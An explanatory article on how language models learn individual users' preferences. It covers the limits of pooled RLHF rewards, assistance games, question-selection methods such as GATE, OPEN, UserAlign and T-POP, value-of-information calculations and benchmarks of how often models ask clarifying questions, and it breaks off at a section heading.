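# How AI models learn individual preferences through dialogue and from similar users

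## What it means to learn one person's preferences

Personalised preference alignment is the area of research on fitting a language model's answers to the individual user. Developers train most language models on the pooled judgements of many people. The resulting model suits those people on the whole, but it contains no information about a new user. To serve that user, a system must find out what they want by asking questions or offering choices (preference elicitation), and then adapt its answers accordingly.

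A physical therapist and a patient might both ask an AI model "How do you treat lower back pain?" and need different answers. The therapist is planning treatment for someone else, so she wants to know which exercises are supported by trials, for which patients and at what dose. Technical terms save her time. The patient has recently hurt his back and wants to know whether he can keep moving and which symptoms should send him to a doctor. A page of effect sizes wouldn't help him and might frighten him more. An answer pitched halfway between the two would confuse him with jargon and still leave out details she needs. Giving both answers is not much better, because the patient would find it harder than the therapist to tell which one he needs. Low back pain is a leading cause of disability, and *Generative AI Is Not Ready for Clinical Use in Patient Education* (Zhao, Bove and colleagues, 2024)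 describes significant gaps in getting personalised, evidence-based information to people who have it.

The same person can also want different answers to the same question at different times. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, gives the example of Alice, who asks a medical question twice. She wants precise terminology when she is studying for an exam, but plain words when she is having an emergency herself. A system therefore has to learn what a person wants for the task at hand.

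### One reward for everyone

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a request with one number, higher for answers that raters tend to prefer. Finally, the team adjusted the language model by trial and error until its answers scored well on the reward model.

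The middle step, fitting the scores, doesn't take into account who made each choice. The standard formula for this step, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater picks answer a over answer b with probability e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the score. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each record holds the request, the answers and the choice, but not the rater's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and proves that the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives.

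Suppose, for example, that 60 of every 100 raters are patients and 40 are therapists, and that they compare three answers about back pain, one plain, one technical and one that mixes the two.

| Answer | Worth to a patient | Worth to a therapist | Average worth | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Technical | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

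The reward model ranks the plain answer first because a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. A language model trained on those scores gives everyone the plain answer, which is worth 0.6 on average, although the mixed answer would have been worth 0.8. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model delivers, which here is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. Giving each group its favourite answer would be worth 1.0 to everyone, which no single answer can achieve.

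The pooled scores also misrepresent the preferences of the group as a whole. In the example, 60% of raters prefer plain to mixed and 60% prefer mixed to technical. From these two figures, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 69% prefer plain to technical, but the true figure is 60%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of models may fit every individual's choices but not the population's.

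What a model learns also depends on who rates its answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them rate information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, as unhelpful, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out, and the students who depend on the grant lose most. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, call the general problem a "tyranny of the crowdworker" and cite one project in which five contractors supplied half the data. Raters can also disagree for reasons other than wanting different things. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed on the best of four answers only about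 60% of the time, although they shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent. Some of that disagreement is noise, and a system that learns from one person has far fewer judgements to average it out.

### A reward with the user in it

The personal version restores the missing variable. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the reward as r(x, y, u), a number for how well answer y to request x suits user u. The aim is then to find, for each user u, the policy (the rule that turns requests into answers) with the highest expected reward for that user:

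π*(u) = the policy π that maximises E[ r(x, y, u) ]

The average E is over the requests x and the policy's answers y. One shared model can serve as the policy for every customer if it receives u along with the request, so there is no need to train a separate model for each customer.

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the forms u can take in software by how they enter the model. u can be a steering prompt, which is text describing the user's preferences. This text can go beside the request or in the system prompt, where applications commonly put standing instructions before a conversation. u can also be a user embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that users with similar preferences have similar lists, or a small set of extra model parameters for each user, often under 1% of the total.

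Li, Bose and colleagues represent u as a preference profile that a person can read and a program can score. The profile lists the features of an answer that matter for the task, along with what the user wants for each feature and a weight for how much it matters. The weights sum to one. A grader marks the answer from 0 to 5 on each feature, and the weighted sum is the alignment score. If the patient puts 0.7 on empathy and 0.3 on low jargon, a cold but plain answer with marks of 2 and 5 scores 2.9, and a warmer one with marks of 5 and 3 scores 4.4. The researchers also require the answer to be correct, so an answer that is wrong about back pain does not pass, however well it suits the patient.

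### Where the information comes from

A new user's profile is empty. Engineers call it a cold start when the system has no relevant history for the user or the task, perhaps because the user has just arrived or because privacy rules block access to the records. Even established users provide little data, and Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from.

The direct remedy is for the system to ask the patient a question, such as "Is this for you or for someone you treat?" His reply narrows down u, and a steering prompt then passes the result to the model. A user who knows what to write can skip the questions and write the prompt himself.

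Other people can supply what the user has not said, but writers confusingly use the phrase "finding similar users" for two different methods. In collaborative filtering, the system compares the patient's few answers with the records of earlier users, finds those who answered as he did, and predicts that he too will want, say, a short daily plan. He never meets these people and may not know that the system used their data. In peer matching, the system introduces him to another person, such as someone who had the same injury last year, and the two of them talk. The patient then gets advice and experience that were not in any record, and he may come away wanting something different. Collaborative filtering can attribute to him a preference he does not have, while peer matching exposes two people to each other and requires both to agree.

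### Origins

Preference elicitation is much older than language models. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to several fields, including decision analysis, where analysts offer people structured choices and infer how much they value each attribute, and recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like. Guan and colleagues point out that language models changed the task because they have to compose an item, whereas a search engine or a shop ranks items that already exist, mostly from clicks and purchases.

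Research in robotics and AI safety produced a theory of why a machine should ask people about their preferences. In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this idea, building on a related model that treated the human as part of the machine's environment. Making the human a player gives her a reason to teach the machine what she prefers.

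In their example, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that takes this at face value, with no prior assumption about her preferences, infers that she favours staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less to her, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) summarises later theory as finding that, in the best pairs of strategies, the human chooses actions partly for what they convey and the machine interprets them accordingly. A user's reply to a question is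 the same kind of evidence.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in a Minecraft-like world where an assistant helps to build a house whose plan it cannot see. The assistant cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158 in simulation, and it also reduced the number that real participants took. The paper contrasts this approach with RLHF, which discourages clarifying questions because it rewards a highly rated single reply. In an assistance game, a question is worth asking if it improves the final result. However, the designer needs a model of how humans behave, and an assistant trained on a poor one may fail with real people.

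Li, Tamkin and colleagues brought elicitation to general-purpose language models in 2023. They had GPT-4 question people for five minutes, using yes-or-no questions, open questions or invented test cases, and then predict the same people's judgements on new examples. The 388 participants were divided among these methods and several alternatives, and each dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would read, which email addresses a program should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The questioning methods predicted better than prompts the users wrote themselves in 6 of 10 comparisons. This is a modest margin, and the sample was too small to establish a difference for the moral questions. Self-description can fall short because people leave out cases they would accept. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later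 accepted one ending in .edu.

The same researchers tried replacing the participants with simulated users, which were language models playing people with assigned preferences. The simulation matched humans well on articles and email addresses but poorly on moral questions. Many later studies still rely on simulated users because they are cheap and their preferences are known. The simulated user in *PrefDisco* answers only what the model asks. This makes the test controlled, but real people usually volunteer some information.

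### What to do, how to do it, and how to check it

Users can have preferences about more than the finished text. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of alignment between user and system. Specification alignment means agreeing on what the system should produce. For example, when a user asks a coding assistant for a "TODO app", the assistant replies with a fuller description, naming the programming language and the features, before writing any code. Process alignment means agreeing on how the system will produce it, such as which code libraries it will use. Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the result, for example by running the program in a safe test environment.

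Questions about preferences mostly serve specification, and designers can easily neglect process and evaluation. In a case of back pain, for example, the therapist may insist that the answer draw on clinical guidelines, which is a preference about process. The patient may be delighted with a treatment plan but unable to judge whether it is sound. For him, evaluation alignment would mean something like a list of signs that the plan is not working, which he would not get from a system that only matched his taste in prose. In this scheme, specification also includes the user learning about the system, since he may need to know what it can and cannot do before he can sensibly say what he wants from it.

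### Individual or aggregated preferences

Researchers disagree about whether models should follow individual preferences. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that they should. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, pooled training favours directness, which does not suit the 40%. Across three such features with independent 60/40 splits, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three, so a model that follows every majority disappoints nearly four in five users on at least one.

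The best argument against personalizing models is that a single model gives everyone a shared standard. People know what to expect of it, an auditor's findings apply to all users, and a user who suspects unfair treatment can compare their results with other people's. It would be very hard to hold a billion differently behaving models to account. Some decisions also have to be made collectively. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, grant that aggregation is useful when a system must finally choose an action. Their sample question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, calls for such a choice because residents share the same streets even if each reads a different essay about them. Critics also raise a separate objection, that a detailed profile of a user can be used to manipulate him.

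Gârbacea replies with "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and technical level may vary with the user but factual accuracy and safety-critical information may not. Kirk and colleagues had earlier proposed limits in three tiers, with national or supranational law at the top, the provider's rules below it and the user's own requirements within both. Such limits settle much of the dispute, since few defenders of common standards object to presenting the same facts in different tones. They help less when a preference affects the content. A patient who wants reassurance above all may prefer an answer that omits the rare, serious causes of back pain, in which case style can't be separated from safety. Gârbacea puts value-laden and sensitive topics in a middle category that requires safeguards, conceding that the boundary has to be judged case by case.

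Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps minority users without making anyone else worse off. That is true only if the system gets u right. When Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models, 29.0% of attempts to personalise fitted the simulated user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. Designers therefore have good reason to make a system fall back on the aggregated answer when it has little information about its user, even if they agree with Gârbacea in principle.

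## Deciding whether to ask, and what

A system that knows little about its user can guess, give a generic answer or ask a question. If it asks, the user must read the question, think and reply before getting any help. A short calculation can distinguish questions that would improve the answer enough to be well worth that effort from questions that wouldn't change it.

### When a question is worth asking

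Suppose a system receives the question about back pain and estimates, from the wording, that the user wants a plain answer with probability 0.6 and a technical one with probability 0.4. A matching answer is worth 1. A mismatch is worth 0.3, since even a badly pitched answer has some use. If the system answers at once, its best choice is the plain version, which is worth on average

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

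The technical version would be worth only 0.58.

The system could instead ask, "Would you like the plain version or the technical one?" Replies are not perfectly reliable. Some people misread the question, and others ask for the technical version and then find that they can't follow it. If replies are right 90% of the time and the system does as the user says, the answer is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93

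The difference of 0.21 is the question's value of information, meaning how much better the final answer is expected to be if the system asks first, before counting the cost of asking. Asking pays if it costs the user less than 0.21 on the same scale. For any question, the general form is

value = (expected worth of the best answer after hearing the reply) − (worth of the best answer now)

where the first term averages over the possible replies. In the example, no question about style could be worth more than 0.28, because a perfectly reliable reply would raise the answer's worth from 0.72 to 1. The value shrinks as replies become less reliable, and it reaches zero when they are right only 60% of the time. At that point, a request for the technical version is too weak to outweigh the initial presumption that the user wants the plain one. The stakes matter as well. If a mismatched answer were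 worth 0.9 instead of 0.3, the same question would be worth only 0.03.

The burden of answering a question is harder to measure. Li and colleagues, who had GPT-4 interview people in 2023, describe the designer's aim as minimising a weighted sum of the user's effort and the mismatch between the system's predictions and the user's own judgements. They suggest the number of words a user types as one measure of effort, but they don't specify the weights. Their experiment compares methods at equal time, so it can't show how much effort a better answer justifies. A designer could estimate the burden from the number of people who give up. If those who leave get nothing, asking in the example is still worthwhile unless the question drives away more than about 23% of users, since 0.77 × 0.93 is about 0.72.

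### How much a reply reveals

Many systems choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, without estimating what the answers are worth. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has none. The 60/40 split in the example comes to 0.97 bits.

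Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from the user's reply. In the example, 58% of replies will be "plain", after which the system can be 93% sure that the user wants the plain version, leaving 0.36 bits of uncertainty. The other 42% will be "technical", after which the system can be 86% sure that the user wants the technical version, leaving 0.59 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.58 × 0.36 + 0.42 × 0.59, or about 0.46 bits, so the information gain is about 0.51 bits.

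A question can gain more information than that and still be useless. Suppose the system asks whether the user prefers morning or evening appointments. If it considers the two equally likely and can rely completely on the reply, it gains a full bit. But if it doesn't book appointments, neither reply would change what it says about back pain. Even a relevant question loses its value when the system is already confident. If 95% of users wanted the plain version, a single "technical" reply would raise the chance that this user wants the technical one from 5% to only 32%, so the system should still give the plain answer.

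| Question | Beforehand | Reliability of reply | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or technical? | 60/40 | 90% | 0.51 bits | 0.21 |
| Plain or technical? | 95/5 | 90% | 0.12 bits | 0 |
| Morning or evening? | 50/50 | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |

Information gain remains popular because it doesn't require assigning a numerical value to every possible answer. It works well when the designer has already limited the uncertainty to things that affect the answer. It can also be the better criterion when several more questions will follow.

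### Questions a language model makes up

The simplest method is to let a language model choose the question. Li and colleagues call this generative active task elicitation (GATE), and several later systems built on it. GATE keeps no profile of the user and no probabilities, only the transcript of the conversation. At each turn, GPT-4 receives a description of the subject and the transcript so far, and is instructed to write a question that is informative but easy to answer. Afterwards, a second prompt gives GPT-4 the transcript and a new case, such as an article, and asks it to estimate the probability that the user would say yes to it.

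An open question, such as one about the user's hobbies and why they appeal, lets people raise things nobody thought to ask about, but it takes effort to answer. A yes-or-no question ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?") is quicker to answer but reveals less. The model can also invent an edge case, such as an article on fusion cuisine or an email address with a plus sign in it, and ask the user to judge it. This helps people who don't know their own rule until they see something that tests it.

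No form of question was best for every subject. Open questions did particularly well with articles, clearly beating having people label ready-made examples. With email addresses, only the invented edge cases beat asking nothing by a statistically significant margin. Yes-or-no questions did better than the users' own written prompts in all three subjects, though the result for the moral questions could be due to chance. The researchers tracked the predictions minute by minute, so the score rewarded speed as well as accuracy. Participants generally found the questioning less demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

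The choice of subject matters because even a skilful interviewer can add little when nearly everyone would give the same verdict. In this study, the participants' verdicts on the test cases had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, where 1 bit would be an even split, so there were real differences to find.

In GATE, GPT-4 writes a question that looks suitable, without calculating whether it is informative. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, ran GATE's open-question version with new participants, and some complained that the chatbot repeated itself. One said that it ignored much of the input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'."

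### Questions chosen by calculation

One remedy is to have the language model propose several questions and let a program choose among them. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tested this in a simplified online shop. Each of the 150 tasks listed ten products of one type, such as phone cases, and the simulated buyer wanted one of them. The system starts by giving every product the same probability of being the one the buyer wants. GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions and judges which answer to each question would fit each product's description. The program then calculates the expected entropy, or remaining uncertainty, after each question and asks the one that would leave the least. After the reply, it rules out the products that don't fit and repeats the process with the rest.

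Ten equally likely products have an entropy of 3.3 bits, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so identifying the target with certainty takes up to four questions. In the test, three questions chosen by the program gave better results than four from either GPT-4 playing a salesperson or a version of GPT-4 told to reason about what to ask. The program's advantage began with the second question.

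Simple arithmetic would explain that delay. With ten equally likely products and no questions, a guess is right one time in ten. A yes/no question raises this to two in ten whether it splits the products five and five or singles out one from the other nine, but the even split gains 1 bit of information and the uneven one 0.47. After three questions, halving the list each time gives a success rate of 80%, while checking one product at a time gives 40%. A system that scored questions only by their immediate effect on the success rate could not distinguish these strategies.

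The method has weaknesses that did not show up in the shop test. GPT-4's judgements of fit are all or nothing, so one wrong judgement can permanently rule out the right product. GPT-4 also played the buyer, and its answers probably matched its own judgements of product descriptions more often than a person's would. Piriyakulkij and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier systems that needed training data for each task. One such system, by Rao and Daumé in 2018, learned from a question-and-answer forum and chose questions by the expected usefulness of the reply, which is closer to value of information.

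OPEN, a system built by Handa and colleagues, reverses the division of labour. The program designs the question, and the language model only words it. GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The system represents a reader as ten weights, one per feature, and an article's appeal is the sum of the weights of the features it has. The weights are unknown, so the program keeps many guesses at them, which the researchers call personas. At first the guesses differ most on the features that GPT-4 ranked highest. The ranking serves as a rough prior, and data from earlier users could supply a better one.

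Each question offers two options, and each option has two of the ten features, so there are 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs. The program calculates the expected information gain for the possible pairs and picks the pair with the largest gain. GPT-4 then turns that pair into an ordinary question, with an invented example article beside each option, and the reader answers by clicking A or B.

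The program then gives more weight to the personas that predicted the click. Suppose option A includes science and option B does not. One persona puts a weight of 2 on science and another puts −2, and both are indifferent to everything else. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first picks A with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. If the reader clicks A, the first persona then counts about seven times as much as the second. The program draws new personas close to those with the most weight and chooses the next question.

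About 40 people tried each version of the system, answering questions for five minutes and then choosing between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The full system improved its predictions faster than any alternative. Predictions were worse both when GPT-4 chose the pairs and when it made the predictions from OPEN's own questions. The wording was also essential, as participants who had to interpret the raw feature lists themselves did much worse, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

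When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open questions worked far better than either kind of paired choice, presumably because a written answer gives more information than a click. OPEN came out ahead because its calculation got more information from each click than GPT-4 did, but that calculation cannot use free text. The ten features are also fixed at the start, so no sequence of clicks can reveal that a reader cares about some other feature.

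The researchers also asked participants to rank the ten features, but the rankings predicted their choices poorly. People can often say what matters to them but not how much. They are also poor judges of how well questions cover their preferences. Those who answered GPT-4's paired questions thought the questions covered their preferences well, but their ratings fell sharply once they saw the test articles.

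### Choosing between finished answers

A system can avoid asking about features by showing the user two complete answers and asking which is better. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which works this way. A language model first writes 20 answers to the user's request. Half are ordinary samples, and for the other half the model generates different interests a user might have and writes an answer for each. Standard software converts each answer into 64 numbers, and UserAlign represents the user as 64 weights. An answer's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching weight.

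In its simplest test, UserAlign describes each dinner suggestion with two numbers, one for how spicy it is and one for how plant-based. A user who chooses a spicy tofu dish over a mild steak can't have weights that favour both mildness and meat, so UserAlign discards all such weights and keeps those that fit the choices so far. It then picks the next pair of suggestions to show the user. The first is the one that scores best on the current estimate of the user's weights. The second is the one that could beat the first by the widest margin under any of the remaining weights. When that margin falls below a threshold, UserAlign stops asking and gives the user the first suggestion.

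The stopping rule is similar to value of information, but more conservative. It sets an upper limit on how much better any other answer in the pool could be, and the system stops asking questions when that limit is low, even if it is still unsure about the user in other ways.

UserAlign needs few comparisons because it assumes that every choice is consistent and free of error. A version without this assumption provably picks an answer close to the best in the pool with at least 95% probability, but it needs many more comparisons. One careless click can make UserAlign discard the user's true weights. If one click in ten is a mistake, only 35% of users would get through ten comparisons without one. The researchers argue that people usually have clear and stable preferences in a short session about a single task. If the choices contradict each other, UserAlign uses the weights that fit them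 best.

They also tested the system on 960 people. Each dealt with either a question about food or a request for an image, with a pool of 40 images for the latter. Some played an assigned character and others followed their own tastes. At the end, participants compared the selected answer with the model's default answer. The table shows how often those following their own tastes preferred the selected answer.

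| Task and number of comparisons | Picked from the pool at random | Selected after random pairs | Selected by UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Most of the benefit came from asking at all. Five comparisons of randomly chosen food answers raised the rate by almost 30 points, and choosing the pairs carefully added another six. The largest advantage from careful selection in the table is nine points, with a standard error of about five, so it could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer among participants playing a character, at around 11 points for food. Participants may also have favoured the selected answer partly because they had already chosen it during the questioning. The numbers of comparisons were fixed in advance, so the stopping rule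 has been tested only in simulations.

UserAlign can't give an answer that isn't in its pool, and it starts from scratch with each new request. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits by adjusting answers as the model writes them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each candidate a probability. T-POP adds a bonus from a small reward model trained on this user's choices and leaves the language model unchanged. It writes two answers side by side. The first always takes the token with the best total. The second adds an extra bonus for tokens whose reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the answers is informative. After the user picks one, T-POP retrains the reward model and keeps it for the next request.

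In tests of T-POP, GPT-4o simulated a user who preferred creative, verbose, concise or uplifting responses. Scores rose steeply over the first 20 comparisons, peaked between 40 and 60, and then levelled off or dipped. On average, T-POP scored 14.7% higher than Amulet, the strongest competing method, but the two scored almost the same on one of the three language models.

One of the paper's own tests makes this less impressive. The researchers reversed some of the simulated user's choices at random. Reversing 30% of them lowered the score only from 0.656 to 0.649, which the researchers present as robustness to human error. But reversing half of them still gave 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward model. Choices reversed half the time carry no information about the user's taste, so much of the gain in this test seems to have come from something else.

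The other result concerns the preference for concise answers. When GPT-4o was the judge, T-POP's answers beat the unmodified model's in 86% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the language model. Stating the preference in the prompt did about as well, winning 86% to 91%. T-POP did better on the separate scoring model and for creative answers. Still, a user who wants short answers can say so in a few words, so there is little reason to ask that user for 20 comparisons to learn this.

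### Values that people have to work out first

All these methods assume that the user already has a preference, even if it is hard to put into words. Sometimes the user has a word for what he wants but hasn't decided what he means by it. A patient who asks for a "reassuring" answer may not have considered whether he wants to hear about rare, serious causes. His first click would record a preference that he might drop after a minute's thought.

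*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) introduces a dialogue for such cases, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. The researchers asked 21 people what it means for a software agent to be respectful. They used a small grid of four orchards, each with its own agent, where one agent could pick apples, collect garbage and wander into its neighbours' plots.

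To start the dialogue, the system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the agent into a few groups of similar behaviour and shows the user one from the middle of each group. The user says in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful and why. GPT-4 Turbo then suggests which features the user seems to be basing these judgements on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and mentions others the user might consider, such as whether the agent helps with the garbage. The user can agree, disagree or go back and judge the recordings again. Next, the system asks about the recording on which its own prediction is least certain. This process produces a set of explanations in the user's words, which a language model uses to judge new behaviour.

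People meant very different things by respect. Their explanations drew on 12 features of behaviour in total. One person used a single feature, three people used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Many said in interviews that their definition had changed during the dialogue, often because of an example or a suggestion from the system. A dialogue that helps people think can also influence what they think, and the interviews can't distinguish these effects.

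On new recordings, the system agreed with its user 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version that used only the first round of explanations scored 59%. Blair and colleagues attribute the difference to structured reflection, but the full system also had more input from the user, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. A small neural network trained on 30 quick yes-or-no labels from one person also scored 59%. A network trained on all 630 labels from the 21 participants did no better than guessing, because the participants disagreed too much for pooling to help.

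The result was different in a second study, where nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve in an unavoidable accident. The dialogue reached 65% accuracy, compared with 53% for its first round alone. Models trained on 30 quick labels per person reached between 67% and 79%. These accuracies are inconsistent with a caption in the paper, which states that the dialogue consistently did better. Participants agreed with each other more in this study, and their reasons, such as saving more lives or sparing people over animals, were easier to list in advance.

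The dialogue is also slower. It averaged 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, whereas 30 quick labels would have taken about eight and seven minutes at the participants' actual pace. Reflection is therefore worth the extra time when people mean different things by the same word and nobody can list the relevant features beforehand. It suits a standing instruction that will govern many later answers. For a single request, or a choice whose considerations are familiar, quick comparisons are faster and may well be more accurate.

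### Form, budget and stopping rule

A builder first has to choose the form of question. If users can name what they want, the system should ask them directly, as the result for concise answers suggests. Paired choices are better for measuring how much one thing matters relative to another, since people's own rankings are a poor guide. Open questions are the safest start when the builder doesn't know which features matter, and the answers can supply features for later paired choices.

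These forms can follow one another in a single conversation, usually with the general questions first. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, call these funnel questions. Their film recommender asks about genres before directors. The reply to a general question determines which specific questions are still worth asking. A system that knows it is talking to a patient, for example, has no reason to ask which effect sizes he wants. Their simulated users can also reply "I don't know", which the system takes to mean that they have no particular preference. Real users need the same option, because if they are forced to choose between two things they don't care about, the system will record a preference they don't have. They also found that storing each question with its reply made the system less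 likely to repeat itself.

The interaction budget, the number of questions the system may ask before it must answer, depends on how long the result will stay useful. Ten comparisons are hard to justify for one dinner but might be reasonable if they shaped a year of answers. With a small budget, the order of questions matters more, and choosing the best next question each time can fail. In the earlier case where 95% of users want the plain version, one question has no value because a single "technical" reply wouldn't change the answer, so a rule that looked only one question ahead would never ask it. Two such replies would change the answer, provided that the second question is different enough for its errors to be independent. The pair is worth about 0.02, and the system needs the second question only 14% of the time.

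Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, plan further ahead for this reason. Before each question, their program explores sequences of possible questions and replies, concentrating on the promising ones. It can't try them all, since 20 answers make 190 pairs and nearly 7 million sequences of three pairs. In simulations, it reduced uncertainty more than simpler rules did in the same number of rounds. Each reply makes some preferences less probable but never rules them out, so later replies can correct a mistaken one, which is much harder in UserAlign.

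When to stop asking should depend on what the questions are for. A fixed number is easy to explain to users, but it means too many questions for people whose wishes are obvious and too few for people who are hard to read. Stopping once the system is confident about the user, as the reflective dialogue does, suits a profile that will serve many requests. For a single answer, that rule can prolong the conversation over details that make no difference, so it is better to stop when no likely reply, or short series of replies, would improve the answer enough to justify asking.

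Sometimes the system shouldn't ask anything, because the user can correct the answer afterwards. In the opening example, asking first means every user has to reply. Giving the plain version with an offer of a technical one makes extra work only for the 40% who wanted the technical version, who have to skim the wrong answer and ask again. If replies are reliable, asking first saves effort overall only when dealing with a wrong answer takes a user more than two and a half times as much effort as answering a question. This assumes that users notice when an answer doesn't suit them. A patient who receives the therapist's version will see the problem in the first line. But if he receives a sensible exercise plan when his symptoms call for a doctor, he can't tell that anything is wrong, so the system should ask about those symptoms first.

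## Training a model to ask useful questions

All of these calculations assume a system that asks questions, but most language models answer straight away. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests and tested seven models on what was left. On the vaguest requests, no model began with a question more than 10.8% of the time.

### How often models ask

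Their benchmark, VagueBench, draws on more than 100,000 requests that people sent to a commercial AI assistant. The researchers kept the 4,930 that already contained everything needed for a good answer. Language models then listed the tasks and details in each request (on average 1.4 tasks and 4.6 details) and wrote two vaguer versions. One version hides the task but keeps the details. The fully vague version cuts the request down to a short phrase with about 19% of the original information.

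In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business meal, at around $120 a head and with a private room. The fully vague version is "Palo Alto Japanese food". A simulated user knows the full request but reveals a missing detail, such as the budget, only when the model asks about it. If the model asks about something the full request doesn't specify, the simulated user says something like "you decide for me". The model has up to ten turns before it must answer.

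The researchers record how often the model's first reply is a question and how many missing items it recovers per question. They also score the final answer for coverage, which is

coverage = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of the user's requirements that the answer covers, and P is the share of the requirements in the answer that the user really has. An answer that covers four of six requirements and invents two more has a P and an R of 4/6, so its coverage is 0.67.

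On the fully vague requests, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, asked between 1.2% and 3.6% of the time. Larger models weren't consistently better.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. A reply that gives an answer and then offers to adjust it counts as answering, even though this is sometimes the best policy, as the arithmetic about corrections showed. Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of the vague requests called for a question, but they could see the full version of each request and so knew exactly what was missing. Still, the models' guesses were not good, with coverage between 0.35 and 0.54 on the fully vague requests.

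Getting models to ask more questions would not be enough. In the *PrefDisco* tests, models could ask questions, but their attempts to personalise still did worse than a generic answer 29% of the time.

### Why training favours immediate answers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which mostly consists of single exchanges and rewards direct answers. In the back pain example, asking first led to a better answer on average, but the training data doesn't include that later answer. A rater sees only the first reply and prefers a usable answer to a question. The reward model then learns to give questions low scores, and the language model stops asking them.

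If this explanation is right, models should be able to recognise a vague request when something prompts them to consider it. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) framed the task as a choice between asking and answering. Given an ambiguous opening request, ten models chose to ask between 53% and 89% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from VagueBench, because the requests were different and many were written by language models to be ambiguous. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the models can often tell when information is missing but don't act on it by default.

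### Telling the model to ask

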